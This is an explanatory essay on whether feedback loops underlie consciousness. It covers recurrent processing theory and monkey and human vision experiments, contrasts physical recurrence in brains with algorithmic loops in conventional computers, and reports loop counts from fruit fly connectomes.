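# Feedback loops and consciousness in insects and conventional computers

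## What feedback, insect brains and conventional computers are

In feedback, or recurrence, later stages of a system influence earlier ones, or a unit's output returns to it through other units. In feedforward processing, signals pass only from input towards output. Brains contain a great deal of feedback, and several scientific theories of consciousness treat some form of it as the difference between experience and unconscious processing. Researchers developed these theories almost entirely by studying humans and other mammals. More recently, the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness extended the realistic possibility of consciousness to insects, and Klein and Barron (2025) write in *Phenomenal interface theory* that a growing number of authors take that possibility seriously.

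A honeybee and a laptop both process information in loops, and almost every program of any size repeats its steps and feeds earlier results into later ones. Yet some theorists grant experience to the bee and deny it to the laptop. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, reports a claim by Tononi and fellow neuroscientist Christof Koch about artificial brains. They claim that an electronic device with the connections and dynamics of a brain would be conscious, but a full emulation of a human brain on an ordinary digital computer would not. The emulation's program would contain every loop the brain has, so the supposed difference must lie in the kind of loop or what it consists of, not simply in whether a system has loops.

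### Consciousness

Consciousness here means subjective experience. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, defines it by pointing at examples, such as the sting of a pinched hand, a tune hummed silently, and the feeling of thirst. These share a feature that is missing from other mental processes, such as the early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from the light on the retina, or your knowledge that pomegranates are red when you aren't thinking about pomegranates. The usual phrase, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that there is "something it is like" to be a conscious system. Klein and Barron assume that this is true of a bat but not of a rock. Schwitzgebel concedes that there is no agreed definition in terms of measurements, component concepts, or causes and effects, but he thinks shared examples identify consciousness well enough for science to start studying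 it.

Intelligence doesn't settle whether a system is conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, grants that present AI systems are arguably intelligent in some ways but treats it as an open question whether they are, or could ever be, conscious. Knowledge doesn't settle it either. *Insect Consciousness* points out that a robot arguably "has" enough knowledge of the objects around it to steer between them. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, find no logical reason why intelligence and experience should go together. But they suspect that the two may do so in practice, because the features that matter in theories of consciousness overlap with those a generally intelligent system would need.

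Self-reflection is separate too, and the answer for insects changes if the definition of consciousness requires it. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1902 essay on the minds of ants by the Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel. Forel reserved "true" consciousness for introspection, which he attributed only to humans. But he also described a more basic form of mind, made up of the things humans introspect on, such as perceptual images, feelings and impulses of will, and he looked for signs of these in insects. An ant that has a felt perceptual image but never reflects on it counts as conscious in the sense used here. The question, as in Klein and Barron's work, is whether the animal has any conscious states at all.

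Philosophers say information is access conscious when the whole system can use it to reason, report or guide action. Experimenters can test for this access, but whether any experience comes with it is a further question. Chandaria and colleagues think some AI systems may already have a degree of access, but they leave open whether those systems experience anything.

### Four kinds of loop

People who say that a brain is "full of feedback" can mean at least four kinds of loop, which differ in length and in what they pass through.

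The shortest feedback loops run between neighbouring neurons, and walking depends on them. In the spinal cord, the groups of cells that drive the left and right legs inhibit each other, so that one leg swings while the other bears weight. Neither group is at a higher stage of processing than the other. Nobody claims that this loop is conscious on its own.

A longer kind of loop runs from later brain stages back to earlier ones. For example, if a coffee stain covers one letter of a familiar word, a reader can usually still recognize the word and may hardly notice the gap. On the standard account, later stages identify the word from the remaining letters and send signals back to the earlier stages that process shapes, which then treat the smudge as the missing letter. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory links conscious perception to this kind of feedback.

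Another feedback loop links motor commands to sensory predictions. Chittka and colleagues give the example of a fist that suddenly appears in someone's field of view. This is no cause for alarm if the person has just raised their own hand to look at their knuckles, but otherwise somebody may be about to hit them. The image on the retina can be much the same in both cases, but in the first, the brain kept an internal copy of the command it sent to the arm, called an efference copy. The brain uses this copy to predict the input that its own movement will cause, known as reafference, and discounts it. The remaining input carries information about the outside world and shapes the next command. Klein and Barron describe the same process in insects turning in flight, where an efference copy cancels the sweep of the visual scene that the turn produces.

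The widest loop, called the sensorimotor loop, runs from the nervous system through the body and the outside world and back. When you run your fingers over a fabric to find out what it feels like, the movement changes what you feel, which in turn changes how you move. Animals use this loop constantly while awake, moving their eyes, antennae and limbs to learn the effects of their actions.

A laptop has simple versions of the last two. During a video call, its software uses a copy of the signal it sends to the loudspeaker to predict the echo in the microphone, then subtracts that echo. The copy functions as an efference copy. When the processor heats up, a sensor detects the rise and the fan speeds up, which cools the processor. This is a sensorimotor loop through the machine's body. Such a loop doesn't require feedback inside the controller. A purely feedforward circuit connected to a sensor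 and a motor will form one, because the motor's effects on the world change what the sensor detects.

### The insect brain in outline

A fruit fly's brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, a honeybee's somewhat under a million, and a human's about 86 billion. Insect brains also differ from ours in structure. They have no cortex, the folded outer sheet that most theories of human consciousness rely on, explicitly or implicitly.

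Much of an insect's brain deals with vision. The two optic lobes, one behind each compound eye, pick out motion, edges and colour and pass the results deeper into the brain. A smaller pair of centres connected to the antennae receives signals about smell. Signals from the different senses meet deeper in the brain, and according to Klein and Barron they do so in only two regions, the mushroom bodies and the central complex.

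The mushroom bodies are paired structures in the insect brain where the insect learns the value of things. When something good or bad happens, small groups of neurons that release dopamine and related substances send a reinforcement signal there, and the connections at the mushroom body's output change accordingly. For example, an odour that came with sugar becomes attractive. The insect's bodily state also has an effect. Other neurons of this type alter the output so that a food-related smell attracts only an insect that has gone without food, and flies learn about food only when they are hungry.

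The central complex lies across the midline of the brain. It tracks the insect's heading, corrects for turns and gusts of wind, and can hold a heading for a while after the landmark or patch of sky that fixed it disappears. Its output combines with what the mushroom bodies have learnt about an object to produce a steering command, which turns the insect towards the object or away from it. The command leaves through a neighbouring pair of regions called the lateral accessory lobes.

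Commands from the brain travel down the neck to the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of the spinal cord, which runs along the belly side of the body and contains the neurons that drive the legs and wings. Sensory signals from the limbs travel up the same way. The cord can do a good deal without the brain. For example, experimenters have produced learned helplessness in decapitated cockroaches. Many animals show this response, in which they stop trying to flee something unpleasant after repeatedly being unable to escape it, even when a way out opens. Chittka and colleagues note the cockroach result and caution against reading misery into behaviour that needs no brain.

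### How a conventional computer works

Nearly all ordinary computers follow a design named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described it in 1945. A processor does the arithmetic, and a separate memory consists of a long row of numbered cells, each holding a number. A shared set of wires, the bus, connects the two. The memory holds both the data and the program, since an instruction is a number that the processor's circuits treat in a particular way. A clock, which ticks a few billion times a second in a laptop, synchronizes the computer, and the processor's internal stores take on new values only at a tick.

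The machine runs by repeating one cycle. Say the processor has reached the instruction in cell 12.

1. Fetch. The processor holds the number 12 in a small internal store, the program counter. It puts this address on the bus, the memory sends back the contents of cell 12, and the counter moves on to 13.
2. Decode. Circuits in the processor split the number that has arrived into an operation and an address. In this case it comes out as "load the contents of cell 101".
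3. Execute. The processor puts 101 on the bus, the memory sends back whatever number is there, and the processor keeps it in another of its internal stores, a register.

Then the processor fetches the instruction in cell 13. This may be an instruction to add something to the register or to write the result back to memory. It may also be a jump, which puts a different number into the program counter. At this level, a loop in a program is just a jump back to a lower number, after which the processor works through the same instructions again.

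A real laptop is more complicated, with several processors on one chip, each starting the next instruction before finishing the last, and small, fast memories close to the circuits that use them. Graphics chips carry out thousands of operations in parallel. But data still move between storage and processing on a schedule that the control circuits set, and Chandaria and colleagues describe the graphics chips that run today's language models the same way. A neuromorphic chip departs further from this design, since it consists of many small units that hold their own state and send pulses to one another, often with no central clock.

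### A loop of two neurons

Take the smallest loop there is, two neurons called A and B, each with a connection to the other. To keep the arithmetic trivial, let each one fire at the next moment exactly when the other fires now. If *a* and *b* are 1 for firing and 0 for silence, then

*a*(*t* + 1) = *b*(*t*) and *b*(*t* + 1) = *a*(*t*).

If A starts out firing and B silent, the activity alternates between them indefinitely: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and so on. A more realistic model would multiply each signal by the strength of its connection and compare the result with a threshold, but the loop would have the same structure.

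In a brain, A and B are two cells. When A fires, it releases a chemical at the point of contact that opens channels in B's membrane, which shifts B's voltage. When B fires, it does the same to A. Each cell acts directly on the other, and both can do so at the same time.

In a computer, A is the number in memory cell 100 and B the number in memory cell 101. The program copies 101 into a spare memory cell, 102. It then copies 100 into 101 and 102 into 100, and jumps back to the start. It needs the spare because the processor can't make both changes at once. Without it, the processor would overwrite A with B's 0, then copy that 0 back into B, and the activity would stop after one step. Cells A and B change simultaneously, but the program has to imitate this with a sequence of steps. Memory cells 100 and 101 never act on each other. The processor reads one and rewrites the other, and it would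 do so just as well if they were at opposite ends of the memory.

The computer therefore has algorithmic recurrence, meaning that the computation its program specifies contains a loop, whatever hardware runs it. The two neurons also have physical recurrence, a loop of direct physical influence among the parts. Chandaria and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between algorithmic feedback loops and "simultaneous reciprocal causal influence between physical components". The latter resembles Tononi and Koch's (2015) requirement, in *Consciousness*, that every part of a conscious system be able to both affect the rest and be affected by it.

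Many programs lack even algorithmic recurrence. Recurrent neural networks have it in a limited sense, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a single pass through a transformer, the design behind current language models, does not. The only loop there comes from feeding each output back in as part of the next input. A laptop does have physical loops. Its processor writes to memory and later reads what it wrote, and in the fastest kind of memory each cell keeps its bit with two tiny circuits that feed into each other. But these loops are there whether the program models a pair of neurons or adds up a grocery bill, and none of them corresponds to the loop between A and B.

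Theories of consciousness that require "recurrence" don't always specify which of the two kinds they mean, and Chandaria and colleagues show that recurrent processing theory can be read either way. The choice depends largely on whether one accepts computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness on any hardware. (*Agentic Large Language Models* gives a stronger version, in which the right computation is also necessary.) If computational functionalism is correct, the numbers in cells 100 and 101 can play the same role in consciousness as the two neurons, as long as the program performs the right computation.

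## Human vision, where feedback was first tied to consciousness

Recurrent processing theory grew out of findings about the timing of activity in the visual cortex. Signals from the eye pass through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. A neuron there responds only to a small patch of the visual field, its receptive field, and usually to a simple feature within it, such as a line at a certain angle. V1 sends signals on to later visual areas, such as V5 (also called MT), where neurons respond to movement, and the fusiform face area, where they respond to faces. Connections also run back from later areas to earlier ones, and sideways between neurons in the same area.

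Lamme and his colleague Pieter Roelfsema analysed response times across these areas in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000). A new image quickly sets off activity in many areas, and then the backward and sideways connections change what the neurons respond to. Lamme came to think that this later activity makes the difference between seeing something and merely processing it.

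### The forward sweep and the signals back

In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), proponents of five theories of consciousness set out their positions. Lamme divides what happens after a picture appears into four stages.

1. For about the first 100 milliseconds, signals travel forward through the visual areas. Neurons pick out features such as colour, orientation and movement. This is the feedforward sweep.
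2. By about 200 milliseconds, the sweep may have reached frontal areas that prepare actions.
3. Around the same time, neurons in later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, and the two go back and forth repeatedly. This is local recurrence, because it stays within the visual cortex.
4. The exchange may then spread to frontal regions. With this widespread recurrence, the person can attend to the picture, hold it in memory and report it.

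Lamme claims that the feedforward sweep is unconscious however far it gets, and that local recurrence is already enough for a felt percept. Widespread recurrence only adds access to it. How far the signals travel and whether they return are therefore separate matters for him, which gives four combinations:

| | Activity stays in visual areas | Activity reaches frontal areas |
|---|---|---|
| Forward signals only | Features extracted, nothing felt | Influence on behaviour, nothing felt |
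| Recurrent signals | Felt, but not yet reportable | Felt and reportable |

The top right combination seems to occur. Experimenters have shown people a "stop" signal too briefly for them to see and found that it still activated frontal regions and made them hold back a response.

Lamme argues that return signals matter because they combine features. A face-selective neuron signals that there is a face, whatever its colour, size or expression, while a person who sees a face sees all of these together. *The Crack of Dawn*, his review of the evidence on conscious and unconscious vision, cites recordings from face cells in monkeys. The cells' first impulses separate faces from other objects. Differences between expressions show up about 50 milliseconds later, and the cells take around 200 milliseconds to distinguish individuals from any angle, by which time signals have had time to go back and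 forth.

### Figures that monkeys saw and missed

The founding experiments used a simpler picture than a face. Lamme (1995), in *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, recorded from V1 neurons while awake macaques looked at a screen full of short lines. In one square patch, the lines ran at a different angle from the rest, so the square stood out as a figure. The monkeys had learnt to move their eyes to it. A V1 receptive field typically covers about one degree of the visual field, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, and fits inside the square. Lamme could therefore place exactly the same lines in a neuron's receptive field, once as part of the figure and once as part of the background.

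For about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the neuron responded identically in both cases. Then it responded more strongly if the lines belonged to the figure. This difference is the figure-ground signal. Nothing in the neuron's own patch of the picture could produce it, so the signal had to come from other neurons.

It's less clear which connections carry the signal. Lamme estimates that information about the rest of the picture has to cross about 20 millimetres of cortex. Backward connections conduct at about 3.5 metres a second, so this would take them under 6 milliseconds. Sideways connections are about ten times slower and would take nearly 60. V1 starts responding about 35 milliseconds or more after a picture appears, so a signal that arrives at 100 milliseconds could have travelled along the sideways connections or made several trips along the faster backward ones.

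In an intact monkey, the extra activity in V1 starts at the edges of the square and then fills in the middle. Lamme and his colleagues removed a belt of later visual areas, including V4 and V5, and found that the extra activity still appeared at the edges but no longer filled in the middle. Lamme concludes that sideways connections, or exchanges with the neighbouring area V2, can detect the edges, while the signal for the interior depends on feedback from higher areas.

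The evidence so far links feedback to the figure-ground signal but not to experience. Three further experiments tested whether the signal disappears when subjects fail to see the figure.

One experiment used backward masking, which hides a picture by showing another one straight after it. A common explanation is that V1 is already responding to the second picture by the time later areas send their signals back. When the mask followed the figure by 50 milliseconds or less, the monkeys located the figure no better than chance, and V1 showed no figure-ground signal. Both recovered at longer intervals. Even at the short intervals, the neurons responded strongly to the angle of the lines, so the picture had still reached the cortex.

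Hans Supèr and colleagues compared monkeys' brain activity when they detected a figure with their activity when they missed one. As Lamme describes the experiment, 20% of trials contained no figure, and the monkeys had learnt to keep their eyes still on those trials. They also kept still on about 8% of the trials that did contain a figure, as though they hadn't seen it. *Two distinct modes of sensory processing*, the team's 2001 paper, reports that the activity after 100 milliseconds was selectively suppressed on the missed trials. This is better evidence than masking provides, because seen and missed figures were the same on the screen.

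In the third experiment, Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998), in *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, compared awake and anaesthetised monkeys. The figure-ground signal vanished under the anaesthetic, but the neurons' preferences for particular angles and directions of movement did not change. By contrast, *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* reports weak figure-ground activity in V4, starting at 79 milliseconds, in monkeys given fentanyl, which relieves pain without removing consciousness. The monkeys in the 1998 study received isoflurane, which removes consciousness and may have blocked feedback from V4 to V1. The two studies also recorded from different areas, so the drugs may not fully explain why the results differ.

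Anaesthesia disrupts more than feedback. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reviews evidence that sensory responses often survive while feedback fails. In mice, stimulating the far branches of certain large cortical neurons, where feedback arrives in several models, makes the cells fire when the animal is awake but not under anaesthesia. But the same drugs also disturb the relays that feed the cortex, shift the balance between excitation and inhibition, and synchronise neurons' activity. Any of these effects might be what removes experience.

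The pattern seems to hold in people. Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues made faces invisible by showing the two eyes versions with lines at opposite angles, so that the face cancelled out when the brain fused the images. Activity in the fusiform face area distinguished faces from other pictures equally well whether or not people could see them. Only visible faces produced strong two-way interactions between that area and earlier visual areas.

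### Interrupting the return signal

In all of these experiments, feedback and seeing occur together. Experimenters have to disrupt the feedback to test whether seeing depends on it. A brief pulse from a magnetic coil held against the scalp can do this by disturbing the patch of cortex underneath.

In 2001, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh used such pulses to time the feedback from V5 to V1 in humans. They reported in *Fast backprojections from the motion to the primary visual area* that this feedback acts early and is critical for awareness of movement. Researchers now estimate that signals take between 5 and 45 milliseconds to travel from V5 back to V1.

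Pulses over the visual cortex can also make a person see flashes of light that aren't there. *Awareness in primary visual cortex* describes how Alan Cowey and Walsh tried this on a patient known as GY, who had lost almost all of V1 in his left hemisphere and with it nearly all sight on his right side. He saw flashes when they stimulated his intact hemisphere, but none when they stimulated the surviving visual areas on the damaged side. Activity in these later areas was apparently not enough to produce flashes without a V1 to receive their feedback.

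But other researchers found that GY could consciously see fast movement in the same blind region, and they later concluded that neither V1 nor feedback to it is necessary for awareness. Signals that reach V5 directly from below the cortex, without passing through V1, could explain what GY saw. *Decoupling of early V5 motion processing from visual awareness* (2020) tested whether healthy people use this route for fast movement. The experimenters showed people patterns moving at 4.4 or 23 degrees a second and gave pulses over V5 or V1 at six delays, from about 27 to 160 milliseconds. They separately measured how well people judged the movement and whether they were aware of it. Pulses over V5 disrupted judgements of fast movement unusually early, at about 53 milliseconds. As the title indicates, the study separates this early V5 activity from awareness.

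GY's case is a problem for the view that all visual experience needs feedback to V1. Lamme's theory can probably accommodate it, because V5 also exchanges signals with other visual areas, and local recurrence among those areas might be enough for experience. If so, magnetic stimulation of V1 tests only one of the loops that could matter.

Switching off feedback in animals has also given mixed results. Inactivating V2, which sends V1 much of its feedback, had no effect on short- and medium-range context effects in V1. Cooling V5 altered figure-ground signals in earlier areas, but in the early part of the response, whereas the theory predicts changes in the late part. *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* reports that removing feedback from later visual areas other than V2 impaired figure-ground perception, yet the animals could still detect that a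 textured figure was there. The paper takes this to mean that the brain can separate figure from ground without feedback from those areas, and without awareness. *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode* asks whether feedback creates the figure-ground signal or only adjusts its strength.

This makes the ability to separate a figure from its background a poor test of consciousness on its own, which matters for animals whose brains we can't compare with our own area by area. It doesn't refute Lamme, who never said that every form of this ability must be conscious.

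### Experience, report and attention

A monkey that moves its eyes to a square has seen it, attended to it and reported it, so feedback in its brain could serve any of the three. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once. Proponents of the theory accept that local recurrence happens but call its contents "pre-conscious", because they think experience begins only when frontal and parietal areas are also involved.

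Stanislas Dehaene, who developed that theory, cites a 2018 experiment from Roelfsema's own laboratory. The team recorded from V1, V4 and the prefrontal cortex while monkeys reported whether they had seen a very faint dot. Visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot. Activity in prefrontal neurons surged when the monkeys reported a dot, even on trials without one. Dehaene concludes that visual areas can't be the basis of conscious perception, since their activity doesn't distinguish reported dots from unreported ones.

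That conclusion is too quick, because a strong response in V1 to an unseen dot is what Lamme would expect from the feedforward sweep.

A late, recurrent signal that is equally strong for seen and unseen dots would count against him. The surge on trials without a dot is also ambiguous, because the monkey may have hallucinated a dot or only decided to report one.

Lamme has his own evidence that experience is separate from reporting it. In the experiments with missed figures, the monkeys' willingness to report a figure varied, and the recurrent signal in V1 didn't simply follow that willingness. In people, some of the frontal activity that researchers once linked to consciousness shrinks or disappears when nobody has to report anything. But most experiments without reports still find parts of the prefrontal cortex linked to conscious vision, which makes it harder to maintain that the visual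 cortex alone is sufficient.

Such experiments are limited in what they can settle. *The methodological puzzle* describes Lamme's local recurrence as confined to visual areas at the back and sides of the brain, where it can't directly influence movement, so a person who had only this kind of recurrence couldn't tell anyone about it. Lamme concedes that the dispute becomes almost a matter of taste if each side picks its own criterion for consciousness. He would rather ask which theory explains the features of seeing, such as its unity, and he thinks frontal activity explains none of them.

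He relies on another experiment by Fahrenfort and colleagues for his argument about attention. It used the Kanizsa figure, in which discs with wedges cut out create the illusion of a shape with edges. Masking removed the trace of the illusory shape from activity in the visual cortex. The attentional blink, in which people miss a second target because they are still occupied with the first, left the trace in place. So the visual cortex can apparently assemble the shape without attention. The two sides again disagree about whether people experience the shape during the attentional blink.

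Attention may still explain some of the missed figures. Supèr, van der Togt and colleagues found in *Internal State of Monkey Primary Visual Cortex (V1) Predicts Figure–Ground Perception* (2003) that V1 activity already differed between seen and missed trials before the picture appeared, so a lapse of alertness might have caused both the missing feedback and the missing eye movement.

### Recurrence and experience apart

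*Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010) gives reasons to doubt that it is either. People may consciously grasp the gist of a scene from the forward sweep alone, which would make recurrence unnecessary. Recordings also show recurrent processing in the visual cortex for objects that people or animals don't see, which would mean that recurrence isn't sufficient either.

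Feedback also has routine functions. Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues (2018), in *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex*, used light to switch off the connections from V2 to V1. The receptive fields of V1 neurons grew, and the neurons responded less to small stimuli and more to those that extended just beyond the receptive field. This loop between visual areas adjusts sensitivity, and the result does not tie it to experience. Some effects of context also persist without consciousness. *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* lists several kinds found in anaesthetised animals. Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, used a procedure in which an image newly flashed to one eye suppresses a conflicting image in the other eye from view. The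 suppression had a small effect on V1 in both awake and anaesthetised monkeys.

Ketamine raises the opposite difficulty. It blocks NMDA receptors, which feedback in the visual cortex seems to rely on. Lamme reports that blocking these receptors weakens the figure-ground signal in monkeys, and that low doses of ketamine make people worse at separating figures from backgrounds. Yet Kordas describes people who became unresponsive under ketamine and later reported vivid experiences. Lamme could reply that some feedback remains, and that a dreamlike experience needn't involve grouping lines on a screen. Still, a loss of recurrence in one visual task is evidently a poor guide to whether someone is having any experience.

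In his review, Lamme limits the claim to recurrence that extends over enough space and time and combines what separate neurons detect into an organised whole. That would exclude the sensitivity loop and most of the effects that survive anaesthesia. He leaves open how far and how long the recurrence must extend.

### What the theory implies for a fly

All of this evidence comes from animals with a cortex, which insects lack. Even so, according to the entry on recurrent processing theory in Mudrik and colleagues' comparison of the theories, other animals, "up to insects", could share the basic mechanisms, and what they experienced would depend on their senses and nervous systems. To apply the monkey results to flies, we have to decide which feature of the experiments mattered.

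The results may have depended on the cortex. The return signals in these experiments arrive at particular layers and branches of cortical neurons, and this arrangement may do something that other feedback doesn't. If so, a fly would lack what the theory requires, however many loops its brain contains. But the experiments never compared cortical feedback with any other kind, so they give no positive reason to restrict the theory to cortical feedback. Dehaene sees signs of conscious access in crows, which also lack a layered cortex like ours, although his evidence concerns a different theory.

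A broader reading covers any sensory system whose later stages send signals back to earlier ones and help organise what those detect. This fits Lamme's emphasis on perceptual organisation best. A fly could qualify, since its optic lobes process vision in successive stages, but only if the return connections help with this organisation. To test this, researchers could look for a neuron early in the fly's visual system whose response changes, after a delay, according to whether the same local pattern belongs to an object or the background. The change should disappear when the fly fails to notice the object, and also when the experimenter blocks the return connections. Behaviour alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because a forward circuit may also be able to pick out a figure. Researchers have extended the task from monkeys to mice, as in *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse*, but mice,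 unlike flies, have a visual cortex.

The distances and delays found in human brains won't apply to such a test. Lamme cites work on patients with brain damage in which information shared across 10 centimetres or more of the brain indicated consciousness. A macaque's whole brain is shorter than that, and a fruit fly's is less than a millimetre across. Delays of 100 milliseconds may be just as specific to large brains. For a fly, "enough" space and time would have to be defined in relative terms, such as the number of stages a signal crosses or how long the exchange outlasts the first response.

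The comparison by Mudrik and colleagues also leaves it unclear whether consciousness depends on the feedback loop itself or on the function it carries out. It classes the theory as a form of functionalism, in which recurrent interactions "happen to" carry out the relevant functions in most brains. A fly that organised its visual world with little feedback might still be conscious if the function is what counts, but not if the loop itself is.

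On the most permissive reading, any recurrence is enough for consciousness. The fly would then qualify, because loops of neurons that excite or inhibit each other are easy to find in its brain. The walking circuit in a human spinal cord would also qualify, as would a device with a few parts connected in a loop and, if loops in software count, many ordinary programs.

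## The fruit fly's wiring diagram and how many loops it contains

Lamme's theory requires loops that run from later stages of sensory processing back to earlier ones. Researchers can look for these loops in a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. For the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, they have mapped a larva's brain, an adult female's brain, and an adult male's brain and nerve cord.

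### How to make a connectome

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of a female fruit fly in four steps.

1. Microscopists cut the brain into extremely thin sections and photograph each one with an electron microscope, which has enough resolution to show single synapses.
2. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron from section to section. It often gets this wrong, so people have to correct the tracing by hand. For this one brain, the corrections took about 33 person-years.
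3. A second program finds the synapses, about 130 million of them, and assigns each end to a neuron. It could do this for 94% of the sending ends but only 45% of the receiving ends, most of which sit on fine twigs that nobody has yet joined to a neuron.
4. The team adds up the synapses from each neuron to each other neuron. If there are at least five, the pair counts as connected in that direction.

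The finished map has 139,255 neurons and about 2.7 million connections. The threshold of five synapses per connection removes false detections, but also real connections that are weak. In an earlier version of the map, it cut the number of connections from 14.7 million to 2.6 million, so loop counts that use the threshold are probably too low.

### Counting loops among four neurons

Suppose neuron A sends signals to B, B to C, and C back to A. C also sends signals to a fourth neuron, D.

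A → B → C → A, and C → D

The simplest measure of feedback is reciprocity, the probability that when one neuron connects to another, the second connects directly back to the first. This is written P(β → α | α → β), where α → β means that α connects to β. Reciprocity is zero here because none of the four connections is returned directly, even though a signal can travel from A back to A.

In a strongly connected component, every neuron can reach every other by following connections in the direction signals travel. A, B and C form one, so three of the four neurons lie in a loop even though no pair is reciprocal. D is not part of it because it receives signals but can't send any back.

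A large component doesn't require much feedback, however. If a thousand neurons form a chain and the last connects back to the first, all thousand belong to one component, even though only one of the 1,000 connections runs backward.

A search for loops can also limit the length of the paths it follows. Within three steps, A can reach all three other neurons, and two of them, B and C, can reach A. With a limit of one step each way, the same network has no loops.

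Which connection in a loop counts as feedback depends on where signals from the senses enter. In a loop that runs from A to B to C and back to A, the connection from C to A runs backward if the signals enter at A. If they enter at C, that connection runs forward and the one from B to C runs backward. To find signals going from later stages to earlier ones, researchers first have to order the neurons from input to output, which is harder in a large network with many routes through it.

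### The counts for the fly

The table's adult figures come from *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Its larval figure comes from *The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023).

| Measure | Four-neuron example | Fruit fly |
|---|---|---|
| Connections with a partner straight back | 0 of 4 | 13.8% (adult) |
| Neurons in at least one reciprocal pair | 0 of 4 | 61% (adult) |
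| Neurons in a one-way ring of three | 3 of 4 | 52% (adult) |
| Neurons in the largest strongly connected component | 3 of 4 | 93.3% (adult) |
| Neurons in a loop of up to five steps each way | 3 of 4 | 41% (larva) |

The larval count is much stricter than the adult one, so the last two rows are not evidence that a fly's brain becomes more recurrent as it grows up. Winding and colleagues mapped 3,016 neurons in a six-hour-old larva. Of these, 480 bring signals into the brain. The 41% is a share of the other 2,536 and comes to roughly 1,040 neurons.

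To find loops, the team simulated a signal spreading from one neuron at a time. Each synapse had a 5% chance of passing the signal on, so a connection with ten synapses passed it on about 40% of the time. The team ran each simulation 1,000 times and recorded which neurons the signal usually reached within five steps. A neuron counted as recurrent if a signal starting from at least one of those neurons usually reached it within five steps. The team chose five steps because earlier experiments had confirmed that a pathway of that length works in a living larva.

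The simulation also used only synapses from axons, where a neuron mostly sends signals, onto dendrites, where it mostly receives them. These make up two-thirds of the synapses in the larval brain. A small group of the remaining synapses runs from dendrites onto axons and contains a higher share of feedback than any other kind. Including every kind of synapse could only have raised the 41%.

The adult count has no limit on path length. Lin and colleagues used a slightly earlier version of the female map, with 127,978 neurons, which lacked many of the eye's light-sensitive cells. Even if none of the neurons added since then belonged to the large component, it would still hold about 86% of the brain's neurons. On average, a signal needs 4.42 steps to get from one neuron in the component to another. Ignoring the direction of the connections shortens this only to about 3.9 steps, but would make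 a much larger difference in a mostly one-way network.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network is "not predominantly feedforward". The 93.3% figure supports that conclusion, but it isn't evidence of anything special about the fly. Each neuron has about 20 outgoing connections on average, and if these went to random targets, nearly all the neurons would still be in a single component.

The reciprocity of 13.8% is more informative because it is about seven times what Lin and colleagues found in random networks with the same density of connections within and between brain regions. So the surplus of two-way connections isn't just a result of which regions are wired together.

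The wiring still has a direction. Three neurons can form a ring, in which A connects to B, B to C, and C back to A, or a feedforward triangle, in which A connects to B and C, and B connects to C. The adult brain has about 280,000 such rings and almost 4 million such triangles, a ratio of about 1 to 14, compared with the 1 to 3 that purely random wiring would give.

In the larval map, every output neuron is at most three steps from a sensory input. But most output neurons also receive the same kind of sensory signal by longer routes, and many of the neurons along those routes are in loops. A short route from the senses to the output neurons therefore doesn't show that a brain lacks feedback.

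The fly is not unusual in having many loops. Reciprocity is 37% in the hermaphrodite nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and about 9% in a small sample of mouse visual cortex. Lin and colleagues warn against direct comparisons, partly because many neurons extend beyond the edges of the mouse sample. Still, anyone who treats reciprocity as a measure of consciousness would have to explain why it is higher in the worm than in the fly.

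### Where the loops are

The return connections that matter most for Lamme's theory run into the optic lobes, the fly's early visual centres. Dorkenwald and colleagues count 8,053 neurons that carry signals from the optic lobes into the central brain and 524 that carry signals back. These 524 are often large and branch widely, and half of all optic lobe neurons receive at least five synapses from them. Tm5c, a type of colour-processing neuron that flies need for their preference for ultraviolet light, gets more than 10% of its input from them.

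The map shows that later stages connect back to earlier ones, which answers the first question about the fly under the broader reading of Lamme's theory. It doesn't show that these connections help to organise what the fly sees. The functions of most of the 524 neurons are unknown, and some of the optic lobe neurons that depend on them most are involved in the body clock.

The optic lobes also have their own loops. The best-connected neuron in the brain, an inhibitory cell called CT1, receives input from 5,080 neurons there and sends output to 6,399. Neuroscientists think such cells adjust the sensitivity of the circuits around them.

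Loops are unevenly spread within the mushroom bodies, the insect's learning centres. Winding and colleagues calculated what share of each larval neuron's downstream partners send signals back to it. (For A in the four-neuron example, this would be two out of three.) The average was 57% for the dopamine neurons that deliver the teaching signal, 45% for the output neurons, and 0.1% for the Kenyon cells, which represent smells and other stimuli.

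That last figure partly reflects the counting method, which excluded axon-to-axon synapses. Kenyon cells and dopamine neurons also signal to each other directly through synapses of this kind.

In the adult, reciprocity is especially high in the antennal lobes, which process smell, and in much of the central complex, which tracks the fly's heading. Two parts of the central complex, the ellipsoid body and the fan-shaped body, also have the largest share of connections that stay within their own region, so signals there have many ways to circulate without leaving.

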